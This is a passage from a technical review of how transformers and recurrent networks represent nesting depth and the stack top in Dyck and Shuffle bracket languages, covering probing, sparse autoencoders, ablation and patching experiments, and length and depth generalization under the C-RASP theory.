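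The real probe's accuracy of at least 85.8 per cent on Shuffle-6 is far above a third, so the vectors contain information about the depth. But the rise in selectivity from Dyck-1 to Shuffle-6 doesn't show that training on more bracket types produces a clearer representation. With more types in a string of the same length, each type has fewer brackets and a shallower stack, so the probe has fewer depths to tell apart. A 48-token Dyck-1 string can reach depth 24, but if the 48 tokens are split evenly among six types, each type has eight brackets and can reach only depth 4. A control that kept the original label frequencies would get easier too and would offset some of this advantage, but the control here apparently didn't. A fairer comparison would test every probe on the same few depths, with each depth equally common.

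These probes recover several counters, each equivalent to a stack of identical brackets, so they also don't show that the network stores the kind of stack Dyck-2 requires. The network may not even have computed the exact depths, since its task only requires distinguishing zero from nonzero depths. Bhattamishra and colleagues had already found averages close to depth divided by length in a transformer trained on Shuffle-2. A classification probe could itself recover the depth by combining such averages with position.

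Tiwari and colleagues make no claim that the network uses the depths they recovered. Singh later tested this with an ablation.

### Reading depth but not the stack top

In Dyck-2, unlike Shuffle-2, a network also needs the type of the bracket on top of the stack. Jiang tested whether a network can encode the depth without encoding that type.

The first experiment used four-layer transformers trained to output the depth at every position of Dyck-(2,10) strings. After the first layer, a linear probe read the depth with 99.2 per cent accuracy, and a nonlinear probe with 99.96 per cent. The depth was the training target, so it was expected to appear somewhere in the network, but its appearance after a single layer fits the hand-built design. The attention in that layer also fits, since all four heads spread it almost evenly over the prefix, with some preference for recent tokens. Jiang concludes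 that the feed-forward layer then extracts the depth.

Jiang then trained some networks to output the type of the stack top and others to output the depth, and probed all of them for the type of the stack top. The test positions were closing brackets that left a bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier on top of the stack. The type could still be guessed correctly 75 per cent of the time from the counts of each bracket so far. If only one type is still open, for example, the counts determine the answer. Jiang therefore compared prefixes with identical counts and identical last four tokens, where guessing from the counts or those tokens is right exactly half the time.

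| Trained to output | After layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type of the stack top | 53.0% | 72.8% | 96.1% | 100% |
| next legal closing bracket | 53.2% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| exact depth | 49.8% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 54.2% |

The networks trained on depth contain almost no readable information about the stack top, and a nonlinear probe recovered no more. The second row is the most relevant to next-token prediction, and it follows the same layer order as the depth-matching network, where the bracket type becomes available in the second layer.

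In another test, Jiang used four stack-top types but trained the networks only to output which of two groups the type belonged to. A probe identified the exact type with up to 59.1 per cent accuracy, against a chance level of 25.1 per cent. Jiang takes this to mean that the networks retain much of the distinction between types in the same group. But if each group contains two types, knowing the group is enough to guess the type correctly half the time, and the probe's best accuracy is only about nine percentage points higher than that.

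The contrast between depth and the stack top did not reproduce in models with 1.4 billion parameters, and Jiang limits the claim to the four-layer networks. In a frozen copy of Pythia-1.4B, a general language model, probes identified the stack top with up to 85.9 per cent accuracy. Counting alone could explain much of that score, unless the test controlled for it.

### Looking below the stack top

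Unlike an LSTM's state, the latest vector in a depth-matching transformer need not contain the brackets below the top of the stack. For example, `( [ [` and `[ ( [` have the same depth, bracket counts and stack top, and differ only in the order of the two lower brackets. The hand-built network for next-token prediction produces identical vectors at the last position for both, so a probe for the bracket just below the top would be right half the time.

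In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) read the depth from an LSTM's cell state with 100 per cent accuracy. They also predicted the stack's contents with ten linear classifiers, one for each level. They trained the classifiers on Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 tokens, and the classifiers still worked on strings of 52 to 150 tokens. However, they trained the classifiers together with the LSTM, which pushed it to make the contents readable. The result therefore shows that an LSTM can store the stack this way, but not that it would if trained only to predict the next bracket. They also trained transformers but did not run these probes on them.

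There is very little evidence from transformers. Jiang trained one group of transformers to output the bracket just below the top of the stack and then probed for it. They scored 0.65 on a scale that combines all the layers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But these networks, too, had been trained to output the bracket that the probe tested for. The missing experiment is to train a transformer only to predict the next token and then probe it for the lower brackets, using prefixes like the two above.

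*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* reports that transformers trained on grammars other than Dyck languages contain the information that classical parsing algorithms use, with local patterns in early layers and a compact summary in later ones. Building from small pieces to large ones is closer to cancelling than to depth matching, but this is only indirect evidence about what happens with Dyck strings.

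### Features found without depth labels

A probe can only detect properties the researcher has chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to encode each vector with a small number of active units, called latents, and to reconstruct the original vector from them. Researchers then check whether any latents match something meaningful.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained sparse autoencoders on a two-layer transformer for Dyck-2. More than 99 per cent of the strings the transformer generated were valid. One kind of latent activated only above a threshold depth, which was usually higher than the mean depth. For example, the threshold was 11 when the mean was 8.3.

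A second kind of latent seemed to match opening brackets with their partners, mostly at shallow depths. Its value at an opening bracket determined its value at the matching closing bracket. A latent that depended only on depth and on whether the bracket was opening or closing could behave in much the same way, because the depths of the two partners always differ by one. This relationship therefore doesn't establish that the model keeps a stack. Menon and colleagues interpret these latents only as a sign of some form of counter.

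The vectors came from the output of the first layer. The depth-matching construction predicts counters there, but the experiment could not show whether the second layer retrieves the stack top.

The autoencoders also lost much of the information the transformer needed to generate valid strings. Menon and colleagues replaced the first layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how many generated strings were still valid. They limited the number of active latents either by penalizing large values or by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents. With the penalty, at most 0.01 per cent of Dyck-2 strings were valid on average. With the fixed number, the averages ranged from 0.06 to 50.0 per cent, depending on how they normalized the vectors. The best averages for their arithmetic and English grammars were 99.9 and 92.5 per cent, so the Dyck-2 latents are a particularly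 incomplete description of what the layer does.

This appears to be the only sparse-autoencoder study of a transformer trained on a Dyck language. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) later used the same family of formal languages, but studied the English grammar instead of the brackets.

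## Does a trained transformer use the depth and stack information it contains?

A probe can read depth from a vector even if no later step of the network uses it. To test whether the network's predictions depend on depth, researchers change the vectors or the attention while the network runs. Two studies from 2026 did this with nested brackets, and their results seem to conflict. In April, Sharma and colleagues removed depth directions from their networks and saw almost no effect. In June, Singh removed a single depth direction, and the networks got almost no complete strings right.

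### Three kinds of intervention

Direction ablation removes the part of a vector that a probe reads. If **w** is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the network continues with

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **w**) **w**

in place of **h**. Researchers can remove several directions at once in the same way, and the rank of the ablation is the number of directions. Removing anything from a vector may do damage, so *Amnesic Probing* (2020) recommends removing the same number of random directions as a control. If that does as much harm, the ablation gives no evidence that the network uses the property.

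An ablation can also leave the information in place. Jiang gives the example of a vector (y, y) and a probe that reads only the first entry. The ablation leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The network fails if later layers use the first entry and is unaffected if they use the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y, because y is still present. When Jiang removed a depth direction from four-layer networks trained to output depth, a newly trained probe read the depth as accurately as before.

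Attention knockout blocks one link between two positions in a given layer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study how language models recall facts. The method sets the link's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, as a causal mask does for later positions. The remaining weights then grow so that they sum to 1. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, blocking the first position raises the other two weights from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. Knockout tests whether information travels along that link in that layer, but it does not affect information that arrived through an earlier layer.

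Activation patching copies a vector from a run on one input into a run on another. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, copying from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether the clean run's vector is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether that vector is necessary to keep the right answer. Patching can reveal only the role of information that differs between the two inputs.

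### Cutting the link to the stack top

Besides their Dyck-(20,10) models, Sharma and colleagues trained models on four harder languages, using 200,000 sequences for each. Their main measure is long-distance accuracy, the accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners. This excludes easy cases such as `[ ]`, where the network can infer the bracket's type from the previous token. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) used a similar measure and compared only the probabilities of closing brackets.

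In the four harder models, too, the second layer put at least 98.3 per cent of its attention on the stack top. (Sharma and colleagues also call the target the matching opening bracket. The two are the same at the position just before a closing bracket, where the network predicts it.) Masking this link cut long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average. Subtracting each model's drop from its original accuracy gives what was left:

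| Language | Accuracy before masking | Accuracy after masking | Guessing among k types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

After the knockout, the models did no better than guessing, as would happen if the head attended to some other bracket, whose type would be right about one time in k, where k is the number of bracket types. The network therefore relies on this link in normal operation. But the knockout alone cannot rule out a weaker second source of the same information, because removing the link increases the other attention weights, which may add a wrong type signal strong enough to hide the second source.

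Masking a random link cut accuracy by only 0.014, and even that drop may come from draws that happened to pick the link to the stack top. Sharma and colleagues do not say whether they excluded that link. If they did not, a random draw would pick it about 1.3 to 1.7 per cent of the time, the share of weight that uniform attention would give the stack top in these models. That would be often enough to produce a drop of this size.

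### Patching in the right bracket type

Activation patching gives separate evidence about when the bracket type arrives. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket and kept the cases where the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket. For example, the clean prefix could be `[ { }`, which needs `]`, and the corrupted one `( { }`. They saved the clean residual stream after the embedding and after each attention and feed-forward layer, then copied it into the corrupted run at one of these points and one token position at a time.

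Patching the position that makes the prediction had essentially no effect before the second attention layer, but completely restored the right answer from that layer onwards.

The complete recovery was guaranteed because no information moves between positions after the second attention layer, so restoring the clean vector there must restore the clean prediction. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the recovery an "architectural identity". The lack of recovery when the vector is restored earlier is more informative. The first layer could have brought the type of the distant opening bracket to this position, but evidently not in a form the rest of the network could use. This makes a second source of the type unlikely and supports the conclusion that the second layer retrieves it, as in the hand-built depth-matching network.

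Changing a bracket's type doesn't change any depths, so they are the same in the clean and corrupted runs. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the network used the depths to find the top of the stack.

### A run that used the first layer

In Sharma and colleagues' one exceptional training run, the first layer specialized instead of the second. They do not explain how the resulting model found the right brackets. The first layer alone cannot have found the stack top, because its attention scores depend only on the tokens and positions being compared.

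The strings `( ) [ { }` and `( { [ ] }` both have `(` at position 1, `[` at position 3 and `}` at position 5, so a first-layer head at position 5 gives the `(` and the `[` each the same score in both strings. Whichever bracket scores higher in one string also scores higher in the other, but the stack top is the `[` in the first string and the `(` in the second. The run must therefore have combined the layers in some other way. Wen and colleagues showed that a second layer can recover the stack top's type without attending to that bracket, so such a solution is possible.

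A smaller experiment with English sentences had a similar exception. Sharma and colleagues trained the same kind of network to choose a singular or plural verb, with up to three distracting phrases between subject and verb. It reached 99.2 to 99.4 per cent accuracy across four runs. In three of them, masking the second-layer link from the verb's position to the subject cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to near chance. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, and only masking both layers had this effect.

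The experiment shows that such networks can depend on one attention link when processing sentences as well as bracket strings. But each sentence had only one subject and no nested clauses, so the network did not need a stack.

### Removing depth and distance

Sharma and colleagues read depth from the output of the second layer with a linear regression probe. On strings like those used to train the probe, its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depths. The correlation fell to 0.18 for a probe trained on strings of at most 64 tokens and tested on strings of at least 128. For a probe trained on strings no deeper than 4 and tested on strings that reached at least 8, it was 0.38. (The numbers of strings suggest that the longer and deeper ones were new only to the probe, not to the transformer.)

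Even the highest of these correlations is modest. The probe accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in depth, so removing its direction may leave much of the depth information intact. In the harder models, the probes accounted for 71 to 89 per cent of the variation, but removing the depth directions did not reduce long-distance accuracy.

A second probe looked for distance, meaning the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by the nested pairs. It turned each vector into 32 numbers and tried to make the gaps between them match the distances in the tree. The correlation was only 0.35, and the error was larger than if the probe had always predicted the average distance. Sharma and colleagues then removed this probe's directions from a Dyck-(20,10) model of width 64:

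| Directions removed | Drop in accuracy, distance directions | Drop in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |
| 64 | 0.931 | 0.959 |

The last row, which also includes the harder models, is uninformative because removing all 64 directions sets the whole vector to zero. At every lower rank, removing the distance directions did less harm than removing random ones. By the standard of *Amnesic Probing*, this is no evidence that the network uses distance.

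Sharma and colleagues go further and say the sweep rules out the possibility that the network uses distance but spreads it over many dimensions. The results in the middle rows are too inconsistent to rule that out. At rank 16 the standard deviation was 0.447, almost as large as it can be with an average of 0.316, so the ablation must have destroyed nearly all the accuracy in some cases and almost none in others.

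Another result suggests that these ablations can miss information the network certainly uses. A probe recovered the type of the bracket at the top of the stack from the residual stream with 100 per cent accuracy. The output layer must get this type from the final vector, its only input, to choose the closing bracket. Yet removing the probe's stack-top direction did far less damage than masking the attention link.

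Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the attention head writes what it retrieves into the residual stream, and the output layer must read it from there. The ablation more likely left enough information about the bracket type for the output layer to use, since a single direction cannot hold everything needed to distinguish twenty types. Removing depth may have had almost no effect for a similar reason.

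### Removing depth from Shuffle-k models

Singh's one-layer Shuffle-k models had to output the complete set of legal next tokens at every position. Singh took the direction in which a probe for the depth of one bracket type had its strongest weights. Removing this direction from the final vectors lowered accuracy at individual positions and reduced whole-string accuracy to near zero. Removing a random direction did not lower either accuracy.

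Whole-string scores again magnify small error rates. If errors were independent, a model that was 90 per cent accurate at each position would get only 0.5 per cent of 50-token strings entirely right, so the collapse could come from a modest drop in accuracy at each position.

Singh passed the changed vectors only through the output layer. The result therefore shows that the output layer depends on the removed direction, but not how the attention head or the feed-forward layer uses depth. Singh leaves interventions in the middle of the network to future work.

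The dependence itself is unsurprising, because the output layer needs a signal for whether each depth is zero, and a direction that separates depths is likely to overlap with that signal.

Singh also takes the sharp collapse as a sign that the model has no other encoding of depth to compensate. But the output layer's weights are fixed, so it could not switch to another encoding even if the vector contained one. Training a new probe on the ablated vectors would test whether one exists.

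### Why the results need not conflict

The two ablations came at about the same stage of processing, but the scores measured different things.

| | Singh | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Shuffle-k | Dyck-(k,D) |
| Layers | 1 | 2 |
| Where they removed depth | final vector | second layer, apparently at its output |
| What counted as correct | every legal next token | the type of a distant closing bracket |
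| What the output layer needs for this | whether each depth is zero | the type of the stack top |

In Shuffle-k, whether a closing bracket is legal depends directly on the depth for its bracket type. In Dyck-(k,D), the next closing bracket must match the type of the bracket on top of the stack. Once the second layer has retrieved that type, the output layer can choose the right closing bracket without knowing the depth.

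Depth still determines whether the string may end and whether another bracket may open. Long-distance accuracy doesn't measure whether a model predicts either correctly, because it counts only positions where a closing bracket comes next. A model could start predicting the end of the string while brackets were open, or an eleventh nested bracket in Dyck-(20,10), without lowering its long-distance accuracy in the closing-bracket comparison. So the ablation does not show that the output layer doesn't use depth, even at the point where Sharma and colleagues removed it.

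Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the final block and describe the ablation of depth as taking place in the same layer. By then, the second attention layer has already found the stack top, so removing depth cannot affect that lookup. The same ablation would leave the choice of closing bracket unchanged even in the depth-matching network of Yao and colleagues, which uses depth to find the stack top.

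Other experiments show that the layer where information is easiest to read can be a poor place to test whether the model uses it. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, to output depth. The probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0 per cent), but ablating its direction there removed less than 1 per cent of the accuracy above chance. The same kind of ablation four layers earlier removed 46 per cent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a similar pattern in transformers that count objects in images. Vectors for the objects had a causal effect in the middle layers, where the count was hard to read, but not in the last layers, where it was easy to read.

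### Does depth guide the lookup?

In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues intervened earlier. They took the directions found by a probe, passed them through the second layer's query and key matrices, removed the resulting directions from the queries and keys, and recomputed the attention weights. The share of attention on the stack top fell by 0.778 with 8 directions, 0.816 with 16 and 0.890 with 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops.

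These results suggest that information about nesting helps the head find the stack top, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the probe's directions take part in the lookup. This is hard to reconcile with their main claim that depth is readable but unused. Still, the experiment is only indirect evidence about depth. Their depth probe has a single output and provides only one direction, so most of the 8 to 32 directions probably came from the distance probe. They also report no comparison with random directions, although removing 8 random directions from the residual stream had already cut accuracy by 0.485.

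The queries and keys of very similar models provide better evidence of depth. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, also trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(20,10). In the first two main directions of variation of the second layer's queries and keys, a vector's angle varied with depth and its length increased with position.

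This is close to the depth-matching design, which also stores depth as an angle. To make the head favour the latest bracket at the right depth, Yao and colleagues add a small recency term to the score, whereas here later brackets have longer keys, which multiply the score.

Friedman and colleagues also kept only the main directions of the queries and keys. With as few as four of the 32 dimensions, the network made nearly the same predictions on strings whose bracket structures had appeared in training. A small part of the queries and keys is therefore enough for the lookup on these structures. That part is organized by depth, but it also contains position, so the result does not show that the lookup relies on depth.

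### What an earlier intervention would decide

The missing experiment is to change the depth information in the residual stream after the first layer and then run the second attention layer. For example, one could remove that information and measure attention to the top of the stack and long-distance accuracy. If accuracy collapsed, but removing the same number of random directions did little harm, that would show that the lookup depends on the removed information.

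Depth is difficult to remove completely. Jiang tried to remove it after the first layer of the four-layer networks trained to output depth, by repeatedly training a new probe and removing its direction. Removing 32 of the 128 dimensions reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random directions. This shows that the later layers relied on those directions to output depth, but not that a head would use them to find a bracket. Even after 100 removals, a new probe could read the depth 31 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. By that point, removing random directions also greatly reduced the networks' accuracy.

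Patching avoids this problem because it replaces one depth with another. Take two prefixes that differ only in their second token:

| Prefix | Depth at position 5 | Stack top | Latest opening bracket at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `( ) [ { }` | 1 | `[` at position 3 | `[` at position 3 |
| `( [ [ { }` | 3 | `[` at position 3 | `(` at position 1 |

Both prefixes need `]` as the next closing bracket. If we copy the vector at position 5 from the first prefix into the second, just before the second attention layer, the depth changes from 3 to 1 while the token, position and stack top stay the same. A head that matches depths would then move its attention from the `[` at position 3 to the `(` at position 1, and the network would predict `)`. A head that had found the stack top by its position would keep attending to position 3, and the prediction would remain `]`.

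The two prefixes also contain different numbers of each bracket, so a single pair would not be enough to show that the trained head uses depth to find the stack top. It would be direct evidence if attention moved to the bracket at the copied depth across many pairs with different bracket types and prefix lengths.

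## Do learned mechanisms survive longer and deeper strings?

A network that matches brackets correctly on familiar strings can fail differently on longer strings than on deeper ones. Length generalization is accuracy on strings with more tokens than any in training, and depth generalization is accuracy on strings with more levels of nesting than any in training. A row of 1,000 pairs, `( ) ( ) …`, is long but has a depth of only 1. Eleven opening brackets followed by eleven closing ones take up only 22 tokens but reach depth 11, which exceeds the limit of 10 in Dyck-(k,10).

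Experiments without a depth limit usually test length and depth together, because longer strings tend to be deeper. If all arrangements of 32 bracket pairs are equally likely, the maximum depth averages about 9. With 256 pairs, it averages about 27.

Longer strings can disrupt a depth-matching transformer in two ways. The positional encodings take values that did not occur in training, and softmax spreads attention over more tokens. Deeper strings add a third problem, because the network needs vectors for depths it never had to encode. (Recurrent networks have their own difficulty with length, the drift of their counters.)

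### Positions that did not occur in training

Yao and colleagues tested length separately by keeping the depth limit fixed. They trained transformers on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. The models had one attention head per layer, vectors of width 30, and between one and ten layers. The score was the accuracy on closing brackets, averaged over three runs. With two or more layers, the results were:

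| Positional encoding | How it enters the network | Up to 700 tokens | 701 to 1,400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sines and cosines | added to the token's embedding | near-perfect | failed to generalize |
| a learned vector for each position | added to the token's embedding | near-perfect | failed to generalize |
| the number i/6000 | in an entry of its own | near-perfect | near-perfect |

Learned position vectors fail from position 701 onwards because training never adjusts them there, so they carry no useful information about order. Sines and cosines are defined at those positions, but the network was never trained on those combinations of values.

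The scalar also exceeds its training range, reaching 0.233 in the test compared with a maximum of 0.117 in training. But it keeps rising linearly, so a head that attends more to larger values will still attend more to later brackets. The recency term in the hand-built depth-matching head relies on this property.

However, the experiment changed both the type of encoding and where it was stored, because the scalar had its own entry while the other encodings shared their entries with the token embedding. Yao and colleagues conclude that an encoding should be both separate and systematic, but they did not test sines and cosines in separate entries, so we can't tell from the results how much each property contributes. The scalar also isn't a better encoding in general. When they trained RoBERTa, a language model that fills in masked words, on WikiText-103, the validation loss was 1.55 with the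 scalar and 1.31 with learned vectors.

### Attention spread over more tokens

Even with a suitable encoding, the stack top receives a smaller share of attention as the string grows. But if it starts with 98 per cent and the other tokens all have equal attention scores, doubling the length, as Yao and colleagues did, only reduces its share to 96 per cent. An eightfold increase, from 64 tokens to 512, would reduce it to 86 per cent.

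*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* first studies the problem in a simpler task, where a model has to predict the legal tokens, which are those that have not yet appeared in the sequence. Suppose a one-layer model with uniform attention scores legal tokens above illegal ones by more than C at lengths 1 and 2. Then, under one further condition on the weights, the margin at length s is more than 2C/s. Legal tokens therefore score higher at every length, but at eight tokens the guaranteed margin is only a quarter of C, so softmax may give illegal tokens much more probability than at short lengths. The guarantee weakens because of the factor 1/s, which normalization can remove.

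The paper then turns to Dyck-(8,10). Its 100 two-layer transformers had four heads per layer and a width of 64. They used rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that scores depend on the distance between positions. Training lasted 100,000 batches of 64 strings with lengths up to 700, and the learning rate and other settings came from a random search. There were four arrangements of normalization:

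- before each attention or feed-forward block ("pre-norm")
- on the residual stream after each block's addition ("post-norm")
- before and after each block, and before the output layer ("peri-norm")
- the same as peri-norm, but also on the embeddings

The main measure was total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. Suppose the correct closing bracket should have probability 0.5, but a model gives it 0.4 and spreads the other 0.1 over incorrect closing brackets. The distance is 0.1, although the model still ranks the correct closing bracket first. The distance also increases when a model puts probability on opening a bracket at full depth or ending the string too early, which closing-bracket accuracy does not measure.

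All three arrangements that normalize after attention did better than pre-norm on longer strings. On other bounded Dyck languages, the two peri-norm arrangements did best and pre-norm did worst. Averaging the weights over many training steps helped a little more, especially with many bracket types, where the next token in the training data is harder to predict. Errors were larger for languages with a smaller depth limit, which the paper tentatively attributes to poorly calibrated probabilities for the end of the string. With peri-norm, the end token's scores still separated complete strings from incomplete ones well.

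These results are consistent with the explanation that attention becomes diluted, but they do not prove it. Normalization also affects training stability, so the better arrangements may have learned better weights. Normalization also enlarges anything that closed pairs leave in the average, the problem addressed by Wen and colleagues' balance regularizer.

Chiang and Cholak's remedy instead multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the length s. If the best score leads all the others by g, its weight becomes s^g / (s^g + s − 1), which approaches 1 as s grows if g is above 1. That would not be enough for the depth-matching head as built, because its smallest lead can be 2/n, which shrinks as the string grows.

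### New arrangements of familiar depths

The bracket structure of a string is its sequence of openings and closings, without the types. For example, `( ) [ { } ]` and `[ ] ( { } )` have the same structure, while `( [ ] { } )` has a different one. Friedman and colleagues trained on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10) and tested on sets of 20,000 strings each. They measured long-distance accuracy, as Sharma and colleagues later did.

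| Test set | What is new | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| seen structures | the bracket types | perfect |
| unseen structures, separate sets for up to 32 tokens and for more | the structure | near-perfect |
| unseen depths, drawn from Dyck-(20,20) | nesting deeper than 10 | about 75 per cent |

The networks mastered the seen structures early in training and the unseen ones later. Murty and colleagues had found the same delay in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, where models generalized hierarchically only long after they had mastered familiar structures. A researcher who stopped training as soon as accuracy on familiar structures levelled off could wrongly conclude that the network would not learn the rule.

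Testing on unseen structures is less demanding than the name suggests. Sixteen pairs can form about 35 million structures if depth is unlimited, so almost any new string of ordinary length has an unseen one. Friedman and colleagues confirmed that a fresh sample from the training distribution gave nearly the same results as their longer unseen structures. The set of seen structures is the unusual one, because none of its strings has more than 30 tokens. High accuracy on unseen structures shows that the networks had not memorised whole patterns, but it does not show that they can handle greater lengths or depths.

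### Deeper nesting than in training

The 75 per cent is an average over strings that also contain many shallow brackets, so it hides how accuracy changes with depth. The networks still often succeeded at depths 11 and 12. (The paper describes this set once as strings of depth at least 10 and once as strings deeper than any in training. If the first description is right, some of them had no new depths at all.)

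When the networks chose the wrong closing bracket at familiar depths, the second layer typically attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. It was rarely off by one level, probably because the queries and keys also encode whether the depth is odd or even. At new depths, the vectors roughly continued the pattern from shallower depths but lay closer together. This is consistent with the concern that a network may not clearly separate depths it didn't have to distinguish in training.

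The hand-built depth-matching network has a sharper limit. It gets its depth vector from the pair (D + 2 − d, d). Once the running count d passes D + 2, the first entry is negative, and the activation function sets it to zero. The vectors for all greater counts then point in the same direction, so the second layer can't match them correctly. The angle that Hayakawa and Sato use has no such limit, although it places large depths close together. Yao and colleagues expected unlimited depth to be hard to learn, and they offer this as the reason Ebrahimi and colleagues found stack-like attention less consistently in deeper strings.

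Friedman and colleagues also made simplified copies of their networks to test whether an explanation that fits the training strings still holds on other strings. One copy, described earlier, kept only the main directions of the second layer's queries and keys, calculated from 1,000 training strings. For another, they sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. Both copies matched the original less well on unseen structures and depths than on seen structures. A copy with eight of the 32 directions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the full network succeeded, so an explanation based on the largest directions would have underestimated the network. Directions that hardly matter on shallow strings may help to encode deeper ones.

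A third copy gave all of the second layer's attention to the highest-scoring token. It matched the original on every test set except unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate. Much of this gain came from cases where the original gave the right bracket the most attention but predicted wrongly because it also attended to other tokens. Diluted attention therefore explains some of the errors on deep strings, but the gain was small, so most of the errors must have another cause, such as attending to a bracket at the wrong depth.

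Despite these failures, a transformer can handle greater depths when its weights are set by a formula. *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures* (Richard, 2024) derives such a formula for completing unfinished bracket strings with a small decoder, a transformer that generates text token by token. With embeddings of one number, the decoder fits a training set of a single string perfectly and provably completes any prefix, however deep. Trained decoders of the same kind did not learn such small solutions. They needed many examples and large embeddings to become nearly perfect on strings almost as deep as those in training, and they did poorly when the gap in depth widened. The difficulty in that task is therefore learning the solution, since a very small network can express it.

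### What counting programs predict

The leading theory of length generalization uses C-RASP, a language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024 and that is related to RASP. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions up to i have some property. It can then compare, add or subtract these counts. Each count corresponds to a head with uniform attention.

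For one bracket type, counting opening and closing brackets is enough. To enforce a depth limit, the program also marks an error wherever opening brackets outnumber closing brackets by more than D.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, proved that C-RASP can express Dyck-(k,D) for any fixed k and D. Their program's size grows with kD, and it nests counts at most three deep. One way to write such a program is to calculate the depth first, and then to count, for each type and each level, how many brackets have opened at that level and how many have closed it. After position 5 of `( ) [ { } ]`, the differences are:

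| Level | Round | Square | Curly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = **1** | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The depth is 1, and only the square type has a bracket remaining at that level, so the top of the stack is `[`. The program finds this type without looking up any position. A mismatched closing bracket would make one of the differences negative, and a third round of counting can count these errors.

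With unlimited depth and several bracket types, this method would need a new set of counts for every level. No other C-RASP program can handle this case either, for the same reason that a recurrent network with a fixed number of counters can't.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) connected these programs to learning by considering an idealised learner that chooses the simplest transformer consistent with all inputs up to some length. If a version of C-RASP suited to the network's positional encoding can express the task, the transformer the learner chooses works at all lengths once the training length is large enough.

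The reverse claim, that transformers do not generalize to longer inputs on tasks outside C-RASP, rests more on experiments. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that transformers tend to fail on such tasks at longer lengths. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the two claims together the "C-RASP hypothesis" and describes the framework as the most predictive one known. The hypothesis implies that transformers should generalize to longer strings in Dyck-1 and in every Dyck-(k,D), but not in Dyck-2 without a depth limit.

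### The October 2026 test

Altabaa and colleagues tested this prediction in October 2026, along with predictions from six other theories. They used one and two bracket types, with depth limited to 4, limited to 8, or unlimited, and drew strings uniformly from all those allowed. The training set had 8,192 strings of 8 to 32 bracket pairs, and the test strings had up to 256 pairs. They trained all 27 combinations of three model sizes and nine position encodings, each with five random seeds.

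The network had to predict the set of legal next tokens at every position, and a string counted as correct only if every set was right. A language passed if at least one trained model got 90 per cent of strings right at every test length. A separate experiment used a single kind of four-layer model, trained and tested on strings of the same length.

| Language | C-RASP prediction | Trained and tested at the same length | Trained on up to 32 pairs, tested on up to 256 |
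|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,4) | succeeds | passed at every length | failed |
| Dyck-(2,4) | succeeds | passed at every length | failed |
| Dyck-1, no limit | succeeds | passed only up to 64 pairs | passed |
| Dyck-2, no limit | fails | passed only up to 64 pairs | failed |

C-RASP was right about length generalization in two of the four cases. Five of the other six theories were right in one case each, and the sixth did not apply. Across all 16 tasks, C-RASP did best, with 13 correct predictions, and two of its three misses were on the languages of bounded depth.

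Only one of 135 models trained on unbounded Dyck-1 generalized to 256 pairs. It had a start token and no positional encoding, which is sufficient for the counting construction. This match supports the counting account, but four other seeds of the same configuration failed, so training did not reliably find the solution even with the right architecture. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that a start token helped transformers on longer strings, though with several bracket types.

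The failure on unbounded Dyck-2 agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because unfamiliar lengths were not the networks' only difficulty. They also failed when Altabaa and colleagues trained them directly on strings of 128 or more pairs.

Altabaa and colleagues gave the same tasks to five pretrained language models, with reasoning switched off. At 128 pairs, no model passed the test for any of the four languages. GPT-5 still had trouble with brackets when it could reason first, but it had to list the legal tokens after each of up to 256 brackets, and the researchers think this format probably caused the trouble.

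### Why did the bounded languages fail?

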